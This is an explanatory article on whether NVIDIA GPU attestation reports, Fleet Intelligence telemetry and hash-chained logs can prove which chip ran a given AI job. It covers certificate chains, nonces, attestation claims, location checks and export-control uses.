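# Whether GPU attestation reports can prove which chip ran an AI workload, and what firmware and kernel integrity checks add

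## What must be shown to say that a chip ran a job

In GPU attestation, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computing for artificial intelligence, signs a description of its own identity and settings with a key held inside it. Someone elsewhere can check this signed description, called an attestation report. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, built attestation into its H100 data-centre GPU as part of confidential computing, a set of features that stop a server's owner from reading or altering what a customer runs on it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) set out the design for cloud customers. Policy researchers have since proposed other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys schemes in which an AI developer would use such hardware to prove facts about its computing to a regulator or treaty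 body that has no reason to take the developer's word.

Suppose a compute provider states that job J, a run of a named AI model, ran on GPU number U from 02:00 to 06:00. This statement contains at least six claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

| What must be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| U is a genuine chip of the stated model | The provider has relabelled a cheaper card |
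| The chip is U itself | The provider presents another genuine chip of the same model, in another building |
| U's firmware was the expected version | U runs an old version with a known flaw |
| The machine that held the job was using U | U sat idle while a different GPU did the work |
| The job was J, with the named model | The provider ran a smaller model, or something else entirely |
| All of this held for the four hours | It was true at 02:00, and the provider moved the job at 02:10 |

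Even a perfect description of U, showing that it is genuine, is the right individual chip and carries the right firmware, does not establish which GPU the machine used, for what or for how long, because those are questions about an event. A binding is evidence that ties a report to a job, or one report to another, by showing that both concern the same physical machine. Much of the difficulty lies in establishing bindings.

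### The machine and who controls it

A data-centre GPU sits in a server beside a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system. The GPU has its own memory, many arithmetic units, and a few small control processors that start and manage the chip. The code on those control processors is the firmware. NVIDIA writes and signs all of it, according to Nertney, and the chip checks the signature before the code runs.

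Programs on the CPU reach the GPU through a driver. Part of the driver, called the kernel module, runs inside the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has access to nearly everything on the machine. (Programmers also use "kernel" in an unrelated sense, for a routine that runs on the GPU's arithmetic units.) In a rented data centre, the physical server, or host, usually also runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into virtual machines. Each virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the hypervisor assigns it one or more of the server's GPUs.

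Who controls these layers depends on the contract. NVIDIA documents three arrangements for confidential computing, in which the tenant runs the whole host, only a guest virtual machine, or only a container (a packaged application that someone else's system launches). NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the platform operator control of the bare host, firmware rollout, virtual machine launches, the network and storage. So NVIDIA writes the firmware, but the operator chooses which version to install and when. The kernel module normally belongs inside the guest, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* tells operators not to install the GPU driver on the host. A tenant who rents a virtual machine may therefore control the module, while the operator controls the hypervisor and decides which physical card the guest receives. The hypervisor can also read and change the guest's memory unless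 the virtual machine is confidential, meaning that the CPU encrypts and isolates its memory.

An outsider can more easily check what ran on a rented chip, because two parties with different interests each control some of the layers. When an AI company runs J on its own servers and reports this to a government, it chooses the host, the guest, the module and the program. Only the chip maker's firmware and keys are designed to be outside its control.

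### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of a piece of code or of a setting, recorded for comparison with an expected value. Makers publish the expected hashes of their genuine firmware as reference values, which NVIDIA puts in a file called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). A match means that the code is the maker's, though it may still have a flaw that the maker has not found.

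Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder signs a message with a secret private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. Nertney writes that NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 and destroys every other copy during manufacture. A valid signature that traces back to that key therefore points to one chip, unless someone has extracted the key.

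The checker still has to find out whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, a higher authority signs each certificate, up to a root certificate that the checker already trusts. For an H100, the chain ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The checker should also consult a list of revoked certificates, because the maker may have withdrawn a certificate since issuing it.

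None of this shows when a report was made. A provider could save one of U's reports in March and present it again in June. To prevent that, the checker sends a nonce, a fresh random number (at least 128 bits long in NVIDIA's procedure), and the device signs it together with the measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), issued as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet protocols, gives the standard account of what this achieves. A matching nonce shows that the device signed after the checker created the number. The measurements themselves may be much older, for instance from the last time the device started, and the device's state can change immediately after it signs. For job J, reports requested at 02:00 and 06:00 show that the device signed at about those times, but not what state it was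 in during the hours between. Requesting a report every ten minutes would shorten the gaps but not eliminate them.

The last concept is the root of trust, the component that nothing else has measured. The checker has to trust its maker that it works correctly. In a typical computer, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system before starting it, and that program then measures the kernel. Each measurement is only as trustworthy as the code that took it. Nertney describes the H100's root of trust as a part of the chip that verifies both the chip's identity key and its firmware.

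### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in such an exchange. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence using the reference values and an endorsement. An endorsement is a secure statement, usually from the manufacturer, that the device can be relied on to measure and sign properly. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is a choice somebody makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that gives a reason for that choice.

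In the example, the attester is U, along with whatever in the server produces evidence about the rest of the machine. The relying party is the outsider. The verifier could be a program that the outsider runs or the remote attestation service that NVIDIA operates. If it is NVIDIA's service, NVIDIA makes the chip, endorses its keys, publishes the reference values and judges the result. The architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles, which may be acceptable to a bank that rents GPUs but would not be to a government that regards NVIDIA as an instrument of a rival state. A verifier under the provider's control cannot work. In NVIDIA's *Personas*, a guide to deployment roles, the engineer who maintains attestation policy and reference values may also be the cluster administrator. That arrangement suits a company protecting itself but does not help an outsider.

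Several of the architecture's requirements closely match the facts that make up the claim about J. Evidence must be securely tied to the environment it describes, or a verifier could accept a report from a different, healthier machine. A manufacturer's endorsement does not identify an individual device, so an enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network cannot simply admit every healthy laptop of the same make. A device composed of several parts needs evidence from each part and evidence about how they fit together. The document gives the example of a router with many slots, where one main slot collects evidence from the others and reports the layout. A server with a CPU and several GPUs has the same structure, and "the machine that held the job was using U" is a statement about its layout.

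### Who wants the proof, and against whom

A tenant who pays for an H100 may want to know that the provider has supplied one. The provider is a commercial firm that controls the host and would save money by substituting an older card. The tenant controls the guest and knows first-hand what J is, so the open questions are whether U is genuine and whether the guest is really using it for the whole period. In NVIDIA's trust model, the platform operator is trusted for "correct launch mechanics", which is part of what a suspicious tenant would want to check. A cheating provider is closest to the lowest of Ansari's three tiers of adversary, commercial actors who want to avoid costs or reporting duties. These actors mostly attack software, for example by altering firmware where the start-up checks are weak.

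The user of a private AI service wants assurance that nobody reads the prompts, and so needs to know which program received them and that it ran inside protected hardware. The number U hardly matters to this user. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference names the model owner, the data owner and the compute provider as the three parties to such a service. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar triangle as a "three-way trust dilemma". The adversary may be an administrator of the host, whom confidential computing is meant to exclude, or whoever wrote the program. The dangers that NVIDIA lists as outside its protections include a malicious guest image, prompt logging by the application, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and physical attack.

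Export authorities ask much more about which chip is where than about what it computes. A 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for security mechanisms on exported chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the act is now in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the mechanisms under discussion are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. The word "attestation" can mislead here, because a company attestation is a person's signed declaration, not a cryptographic report. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "potentially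 infeasible", while a sponsor of the bill says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 NVIDIA began to require by contract that young cloud companies outside the United States run its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. The adversary here is a buyer or reseller who has the chips in hand and may have acquired them lawfully. The Business Times writes that US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, took part in smuggling NVIDIA products to China; the company denies wrongdoing. Ansari's middle tier, well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions, can also use commercially available equipment for physical attacks, including measuring a chip's power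 draw to work out its keys and disturbing its voltage to make a check fail.

The task is hardest for a state that wants to check whether another state is keeping their agreement on AI computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task in two. The checking state has to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing were as described, and that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Every claim about J and U between 02:00 and 06:00 could be accurate even if the violation took place on U during the other twenty hours of the day, or on a chip that nobody declared. The state being checked owns the buildings and may have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari argues that such work is too slow and costly to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries more about a backdoor inserted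 during design or manufacture. He therefore recommends hardware on which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, rather than hardware that nobody can ever break. Baker and colleagues also count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into the chips.

### Three positions

People choosing evidence for a claim like the one about J tend toward one of three positions. Some rely on scheduler logs, billing data and fleet telemetry, which providers already collect and an auditor can compare. Others argue that records written by the provider's own software cannot convince anyone who distrusts the provider, and that the GPU maker's signed report is the proper foundation. A third group argues that a claim about physical work needs physical measurement, so the outsider should time the chip's answers or meter its power. These positions can be combined,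 and Baker and colleagues recommend layers of largely independent evidence.

The positions differ first on whether a valid report from U shows that U did the work, or only that U exists and answered a challenge. They also differ on whether any of the evidence identifies the program and the model. A narrower dispute is about how much deception is still possible for an operator who passes firmware and kernel module checks. The last dispute is about an owner who can open the server, attach instruments to it and take as long as needed.

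## The case for audit logs and fleet telemetry

Most data centres already keep records that could answer a question about job J. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which server, records who submitted J, which GPUs it assigned and when the job started and ended. The billing system turns those hours into an invoice. Monitoring software collects telemetry, which is frequent readings of each GPU's temperature, power draw and activity. Unlike an attestation report, which describes a device and its settings, the scheduler's log names the customer and the job.

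These records also cover chips that cannot sign anything. NVIDIA offers its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, show that version 1.4 extended the service to two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. The service's signed checks work only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. These checks run once a day or on demand, whereas telemetry arrives in near real time. If a provider moved J off U at 02:10, a signed check at noon would not detect the move, but telemetry, if not falsified, would show U's power draw falling.

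The best argument for records is that a false one has to agree with many others. Suppose the provider states that U ran J from 02:00 to 06:00 at an average of 600 watts. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists, among the data the service's software collects, a counter of the energy each GPU has used since its driver last loaded. Over those four hours, that counter should rise by 600 × 14,400 = 8.64 million joules, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours. If the model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, the telemetry should show at least that much GPU memory in use. The tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, should be busy for much of the period, and the server's last boot should be before 02:00. The customer should have an invoice for four hours. A provider who invents J afterward has to make all these records match, and one who has made a mistake will find it quickly.

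This agreement is stronger evidence when the records come from different parties. The provider controls the scheduler, the billing system and the telemetry, so one careful forger could make all three agree. The customer's invoice, the network carrier's traffic records and the power company's meter readings come from other parties, but the traffic records and meter readings are coarse. In a building that draws 20 megawatts, a 600-watt GPU accounts for 0.003% of the meter reading.

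### How a GPU's number reaches the log

A log can state that J ran on U only because some program queried the hardware for its number. Ordinary programs cannot query the GPU directly, so they call the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions for this purpose. NVML passes the request to the kernel module, which passes it to the GPU, and the answer returns the same way. NVIDIA's *Architecture* places the Fleet Intelligence agent, which runs on each server, at the opposite end of this path from the GPU. Another program, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), often sits between the agent and NVML and gathers the readings.

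Suppose the machine really contains V, a different genuine card, and the operator wants the log to show U. The number passes through seven places:

1. The card returns V's number. To change the answer here, the operator would have to alter what the card stores or run firmware that NVIDIA has not signed.
2. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor, which assigns the card, can also alter the traffic between the card and the kernel module unless something encrypts it. The agent may well run in such a guest: the sample disk in NVIDIA's list of collected data is a virtual one.
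3. The kernel module receives V's number and can return U's. Anyone with full administrator rights over the operating system can try to load a modified module, and one such module has run on a machine whose GPU passed attestation.
4. NVML is an ordinary file. The operator can replace it with a library that passes on every question except the one about the serial number.
5. In clusters that use Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, the agent finds DCGM through a network address in its settings. The operator can point that address at a program that imitates DCGM.
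6. The agent's source code is public. Customers can therefore check what it sends, but they can also build a version that sends U's number. The agent reports its own version, and the altered copy can report the official one.
7. The agent exports its health data from a small database on the server, according to pkg.go.dev's *Fleet Intelligence Agent*, a page in a public index of software packages. The operator can edit the database before the export.

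One change at any point from the second to the seventh is enough, even if everything downstream works as designed. If V is the same model as U, the operator need not fake anything else, because V's real power, memory and temperature readings will look right under U's name. Passing off an older card takes more work, because the operator also has to fake the product name, architecture, memory size and clock speeds, and make the performance plausible. An operator who owns one real H100 could record its telemetry during a similar job and play it back.

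Faults that NVIDIA has since fixed show how directly the service depends on what the software returns. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the service displayed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs before version 1.3. Another fault stopped the agent from sending its initial inventory if NVML could not detect one of the GPUs in a server. The agent now sends data for the GPUs that NVML can detect. This is sensible for maintenance, but an operator who hides a GPU from NVML could keep it out of the agent's telemetry.

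NVIDIA has a second collector that works out of band, meaning it takes readings without going through the server's operating system. This makes forgery harder, because an operator who altered only the kernel module could end up with two records that disagree. However, the operator usually administers the out-of-band equipment too, so the second record, though collected separately, is still under the operator's control. An outsider also can't assume that the operator's security tools would reveal a change made by someone other than the operator. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents a demonstration with NVIDIA of how a compromise could affect a model without traditional security controls detecting it.

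### Tamper-evident logs

A provider could also write true entries and change them months later, when an auditor asks for them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let e_i be the i-th entry in the log, H a hash function, and || the joining of two strings end to end. Each entry then has a hash

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

with an agreed starting value h_0. Because each hash includes the one before it, the last hash depends on every entry in the log and on their order.

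In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry is a six-digit number made up of the time followed by the GPU number, so 020017 means that J was on GPU 17 at 02:00. H is the remainder after dividing by 97, and h_0 is 00. The right-hand column shows what happens if the provider later changes the middle entry to GPU 18.

| Entry | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00, J starts on GPU 17 | 00020017 gives 35 | 00020017 gives 35 |
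| 04:00, J is still on GPU 17 | 35040017 gives 28 | 35040018 gives 29 |
| 06:00, J ends on GPU 17 | 28060017 gives 51 | 29060017 gives 78 |

An auditor who wrote down 51 at six o'clock will compute 78 from the altered log. Division by 97 is far too weak for real use, because changing the middle entry to 040114, which puts J on GPU 14 at 04:01, leaves every hash unchanged. Nobody can feasibly find such a replacement with a function like SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs.

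The chain cannot reveal tampering if the provider keeps the only copy, because the provider can change the entry, recompute the later hashes and present 78 as the original result. A signature on the last hash identifies who vouches for the log, but the provider can sign the new version too. Sending the last hash to an outside timestamping service solves this. The service signs 51 together with the time it arrived, and the provider can no longer produce a different log that matches the signed hash.

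If the provider deposits a single hash at 06:01, it has had four hours to compose all three entries. Depositing a hash of each entry within a minute would force it to invent any false entries as it goes. A timestamp shows only that an entry existed by a certain moment, so the provider could still have written the 04:00 entry in advance. To rule this out, the auditor can send a nonce at 04:00 for the provider to include in that entry.

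A provider could also keep two hash chains and show a different one to each auditor. Publishing the hashes where all the auditors can see them would expose this. Omissions are harder to detect. If the owner of job J also ran a second job that nobody logged, the chain would still be internally consistent, and the auditor would need some other record to discover the missing job.

None of these measures shows whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Suppose J was on GPU 18 all along, but the modified kernel module returned 17. The software writes 020017, 040017 and 060017, the chain ends in 51, and the timestamps are genuine. Every check passes, but the auditor has learned only that the provider's account has not changed since six o'clock.

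Fleet Intelligence offers a practical tool similar to this scheme, the signed inventory report. NVIDIA signs the report's data and the time it was generated, and says a valid signature proves that its service produced both and that nobody has altered them since. An auditor no longer has to trust a spreadsheet that the provider prepared. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* shows that the records include when each machine joined the service and when it was removed, so removing a machine leaves a trace. NVIDIA does not publish the signatures in a public log, so outsiders have to trust it not to sign two different versions. The signature also cannot correct a serial number that was wrong when the agent sent it.

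### What Fleet Intelligence collects and what the GPU signs

NVIDIA first presented the service as a maintenance tool. Its earlier announcement described optional software that customers install and manage themselves, and said that NVIDIA GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November 2026 that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with the system to become official NVIDIA partners. The requirement for young cloud companies outside the United States, which NVIDIA calls neoclouds, followed on 30 November. NVIDIA's announcement describes the tool as a way for these companies to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid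 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date or list of covered models.

The requirement makes the telemetry weaker evidence. An operator who installs monitoring software to find failing GPUs has no reason to feed it false readings, but a reseller who needs a clean record to receive more chips does. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it win approval. A smuggler could adopt it for the same reason as an honest company.

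The agent sends a description of the machine once, and again when something changes: its name, network addresses, operating system, driver version and last boot time, and each GPU's model, serial number and firmware version. It also sends regular readings of clock speeds, temperatures, memory use, errors, power, energy and the activity of the different arithmetic units. NVIDIA's list of collected data contains no job names, user names or model names. Fleet Intelligence could support the claim that U was busy from 02:00 to 06:00, but the provider's scheduler would have to supply the link to J.

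Signed GPU reports reach Fleet Intelligence separately from the telemetry. According to NVIDIA, the agent requests an attestation report from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The result appears in the inventory beside the telemetry. NVIDIA does not describe any GPU signature on the telemetry itself, which reaches Fleet Intelligence through DCGM and the agent. Hopper GPUs get no signed check in Fleet Intelligence, although the H100 can produce attestation reports for confidential computing. If U is an H100, everything Fleet Intelligence records about it is a software reading. If U is a Blackwell GPU, Fleet Intelligence may also hold one signed check from some time that day, but that check would not show what U was doing at 04:00.

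### How the service places a GPU on the map

NVIDIA's technical pages and the press give different accounts of how the service determines location. According to the technical pages, the customer largely declares it. NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the operator assigns each machine to a "compute zone" when enrolling it, and the agent passes that label to the service. *Grouping and Tagging* adds that a zone has a location and should represent a region or a data centre, but that customers may use the groups as they see fit. The agent also collects the machine's public internet address, which roughly indicates where the machine is, but an operator can change the apparent location by routing traffic through a server in another country.

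The Decoder, relaying Reuters, reported that NVIDIA's software times the communication between a customer's machine and NVIDIA's servers and infers from the delay which country the processors are in. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply rules out a distant machine. The Decoder put the accuracy at about that of other internet-based services. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted at the time that NVIDIA had demonstrated the feature only in private and had not formally confirmed it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* attributes the same method to the system that NVIDIA now requires.

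NVIDIA's statement of 30 November does not explain the method, and its list of collected data includes no measurement of latency (delay). The release notes for version 1.5 mention measuring latency on the route that carries machine information to the service, but give performance monitoring as the purpose. NVIDIA could time the connection from its own end without the measurement appearing in the agent's listed data, so the documents do not contradict the press reports, but they do not confirm them either.

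The best published estimate of how accurately network delay can locate a GPU comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported by two news outlets. Voltgrid News gives the figure as about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It may also be too coarse to show which side of some borders a GPU is on. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, for example, and the US government considers both countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The test also measures the location of whichever computer responds. If the agent responds from a server in Singapore but sends readings from a GPU elsewhere, the delay shows only where the server is. Tenants can run similar delay tests, but they face the same problem. NVIDIA is continuing its inspections at customer sites, where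 a person can look for the card.

Even knowing a GPU's exact location would leave part of the new US policy unchecked. Rules that took effect on 19 November require a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A GPU can stay in its permitted building in Malaysia while a barred company rents it over the internet. Neither its location nor its telemetry would identify the customer. To do that, an auditor needs the provider's customer and billing records, plus any further evidence from banks, carriers and the customers themselves.

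## The case for the GPU maker's signed report

An operator can change a GPU's serial number at six places between the card and the log, and nothing in the number reveals the change. NVIDIA addresses this by having the GPU sign what it reports. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU at manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. From this NVIDIA concludes that attestation "cryptographically proves GPU hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware".

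The signed report still passes through much the same software as the serial number. According to Intel (2026), which makes CPUs and runs the Intel Trust Authority verification service, the NVIDIA driver on the server supplies the GPU's evidence. The operator can therefore delay the report, discard it, or request one from another genuine card. But changing U's identity to V's in a finished report would break the signature, and the operator has no key to make a new one. The outsider therefore no longer has to trust the kernel module, NVML or a monitoring agent to relay the contents accurately. Intel cautions that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment, so a confidential virtual machine should also supply a CPU quote.

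Most of the code on the GPU's side is secret. The best outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, who observed the mechanism from the CPU's side. They intercepted the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, extracted the reports and certificates, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

### From the fused key to the signing key

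The key in the fuses is the device identity key, the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair used for signing. NVIDIA keeps the public half to issue the chip's device identity certificate, which identifies the holder of the private key as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU does not sign reports with this key. During start-up, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU runs code from read-only memory, which loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. In outline,

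`AK = f(S, M)`

where S is the secret, M the firmware measurements and f a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the operator updates the measured firmware, M changes and the GPU ends up with an unrelated attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. The certificate also carries an identifier for the firmware, which a verifier compares with the one in the report. A chip that started with one version of that firmware therefore cannot present a certificate from another version without a visible mismatch.

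Above the device identity certificate are three more, which makes a chain of five.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model authority | The kernel module |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | The kernel module |
| Root | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

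The kernel module also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own. Otherwise, a provider could create five certificates with matching keys and use the last key to sign a report for a GPU that does not exist. Every signature in that chain would be valid, and the forgery fails only because its root is not the one the verifier already holds. The provisioner and model certificates can safely come from a module that the operator controls, because a forged one would lack a valid signature from the authority above it.

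Public sources disagree about which part of the GPU produces the report. NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have three documented security processors: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's developer conference assigned attestation to FSP. NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, and on that basis Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the device identity key. But they also link the device identity certificate to GSP's read-only start-up code. In a user's outline on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver requests the signed measurements from GSP, although GSP could be forwarding the request.

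Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved signing from one processor to another as the design evolved. They argue that it makes no difference to security which processor signs, because FSP and SEC2 are both inside the part of the system that a user has to trust anyway. That is right as long as all the processors are sound. If somebody finds a flaw in one processor's firmware, an outsider would need to know whether that processor signs the reports to judge whether old ones can still be trusted. NVIDIA's public documents do not make this clear.

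### How a verifier checks the report

Suppose the outsider wants to check U at 02:00. They generate a nonce and send it to the provider, whose software passes it to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, a guide to its attestation tools, advises users to supply a nonce every time in production. The reply contains the report and the certificate chain, each encoded as ordinary text, so the provider can send them to a verifier on another machine.

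The verifier first follows the certificate chain up to its own copy of the root, and checks NVIDIA's online status service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. Each status query includes its own nonce, so an operator cannot replay an old "good" response for a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked. The verifier then uses the public key in the attestation certificate to check the report's signature, and compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.

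The verifier then checks the report's contents. The report has 64 measurement records, each giving the measurement's format, its size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the GPU driver and of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses those versions to fetch two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and checks NVIDIA's signature on both. It then compares the records with the reference values. If any record doesn't match, it determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

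NVIDIA marks the reference files for pre-release drivers with a certificate "on hold", a form of revocation. According to *Releases*, NVIDIA's history of its remote service, attestation used to pass despite this mark, but since December 2024 it fails unless the person asking has opted in. The earlier passes came with a warning, which an outsider reading an older result should look for.

When everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state. In full confidential computing mode, the driver accepts no work before that. However, NVIDIA (2025) notes that users can also set the ready state by hand, so J running on U in this mode does not show that anyone checked U's report. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up, though its release notes recommend regular attestations.

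### What a result shows about U

The outsider may never see the 64 records, because verification services usually return a shorter, signed list of named claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines these claims, and Intel publishes a sample list for a server with Blackwell GPUs. The table gives the main claims for the first GPU in that sample, and what each would support if that GPU were U.

| Claim | Sample value | What a reader can conclude about U |
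|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | U has this chip design |
| `ueid` | A 48-digit number | U is a particular chip, if the reader has its number on file |
| `eat_nonce` | 64 hexadecimal digits | U signed after the reader made the nonce, if the reader recognises it |
| `measres` | success | U's measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values |
| `secboot` | true | U had secure boot switched on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | U's debugging facilities were off |
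| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | Nobody altered the report after U signed it |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires 31 December 9999 | U's key traces back to NVIDIA, which had not revoked it |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true | The firmware identifier in U's certificate matches the report |

The GPU's certificates expire in the year 9999, so in practice they never lapse. If somebody extracts U's key, a careful verifier will reject the key only if it has been revoked. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in late 2027, so a verifier has to renew those.

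To detect a reused report, an outsider has to compare `eat_nonce` with the nonce they sent. The accompanying claim, `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match`, is true when the nonce in the report equals the one in the request, whoever chose it. In Intel's procedure for checking a GPU alone, client software generates the nonce, and that software may be running on the provider's machine. A provider could then submit an old report with its old nonce and receive a new result in which everything matches.

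The sample gives a different `ueid` for each GPU, which makes it the obvious claim for identifying U. NVIDIA defines it only as "Universal Entity Id" and does not say whether it stays the same for the life of a chip. It probably does, because NVIDIA's results use the Entity Attestation Token format, an internet standard that requires a `ueid` to be permanent. But NVIDIA does not explain how it generates the number, and the attestation key, which is also unique to the chip, changes when the measured firmware changes. A cautious auditor would therefore also record the public key in U's device identity certificate. That key cannot change, because its private half is in the fuses. The certificate is in the evidence that the GPU returns but not in the finished result, so the auditor has to ask for both the evidence and the result.

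Someone also has to connect these identifiers to a physical card. Version 1.0 of the claims included the GPU's UUID, which ordinary management software displays. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 leave it out, and none of the three has a claim for the serial number on the label. The auditor therefore needs a list pairing each `ueid` with a serial number, and the safest time to compile it is when somebody can see the card, at delivery or during an inspection.

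The `hwmodel` claim names a chip design, such as GB100, and NVIDIA sells one design in several products. The H100 and the much slower H20, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules for China, both use the GH100 design. A value of GH100 would show that the card is not a relabelled older generation, which is the tenant's usual worry, but an export auditor would need more evidence to tell whether it is an H100 or an H20.

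NVIDIA's definitions are not always up to date either. The version 3.0 list defines `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check` as true if the GPU's architecture is Ampere or Hopper, but in Intel's sample it is true for Blackwell GPUs. A reader who took the definition literally would wrongly conclude that those GPUs were Ampere or Hopper.

Intel suggests that users who want a simple pass or fail look first at `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, which covers every GPU in the request. But the provider's software assembles the request, so if a server has eight GPUs and the provider submits evidence only from the two that will pass, the overall result is still true. The outsider should know how many GPUs to expect and check each `ueid` against the list. The signed result contains a hash of each GPU's claims, so the provider cannot later swap one GPU's details for another's.

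With a good result and such a list, an outsider can accept the first three of the six statements about J: at the moment of signing, the chip was genuine and of the stated design, it was U, and it carried the expected firmware. Version 3.0 adds an optional claim about the physical links between a GPU and the NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. It has no claim about which virtual machine was using U, which program or model was running, or how busy U was. The result includes the driver version, but this does not show that the kernel module on the CPU was unmodified.

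### Who does the checking

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's own NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA allows local checking for sites with no network connection but warns that local revocation data may be out of date and that somebody may have tampered with the local verifier. These are good reasons for a tenant to use NRAS instead of running the verifier inside the rented machine, but they are weaker for an outsider who receives the evidence over a network or on a disk and runs the verifier on their own computer, with a connection to NVIDIA's status service.

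| Method | Who compares the report with the reference values | Who supplies the reference values and revocation status |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's own computer | The outsider | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority, standard method | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority with its local verifier | Intel | NVIDIA |

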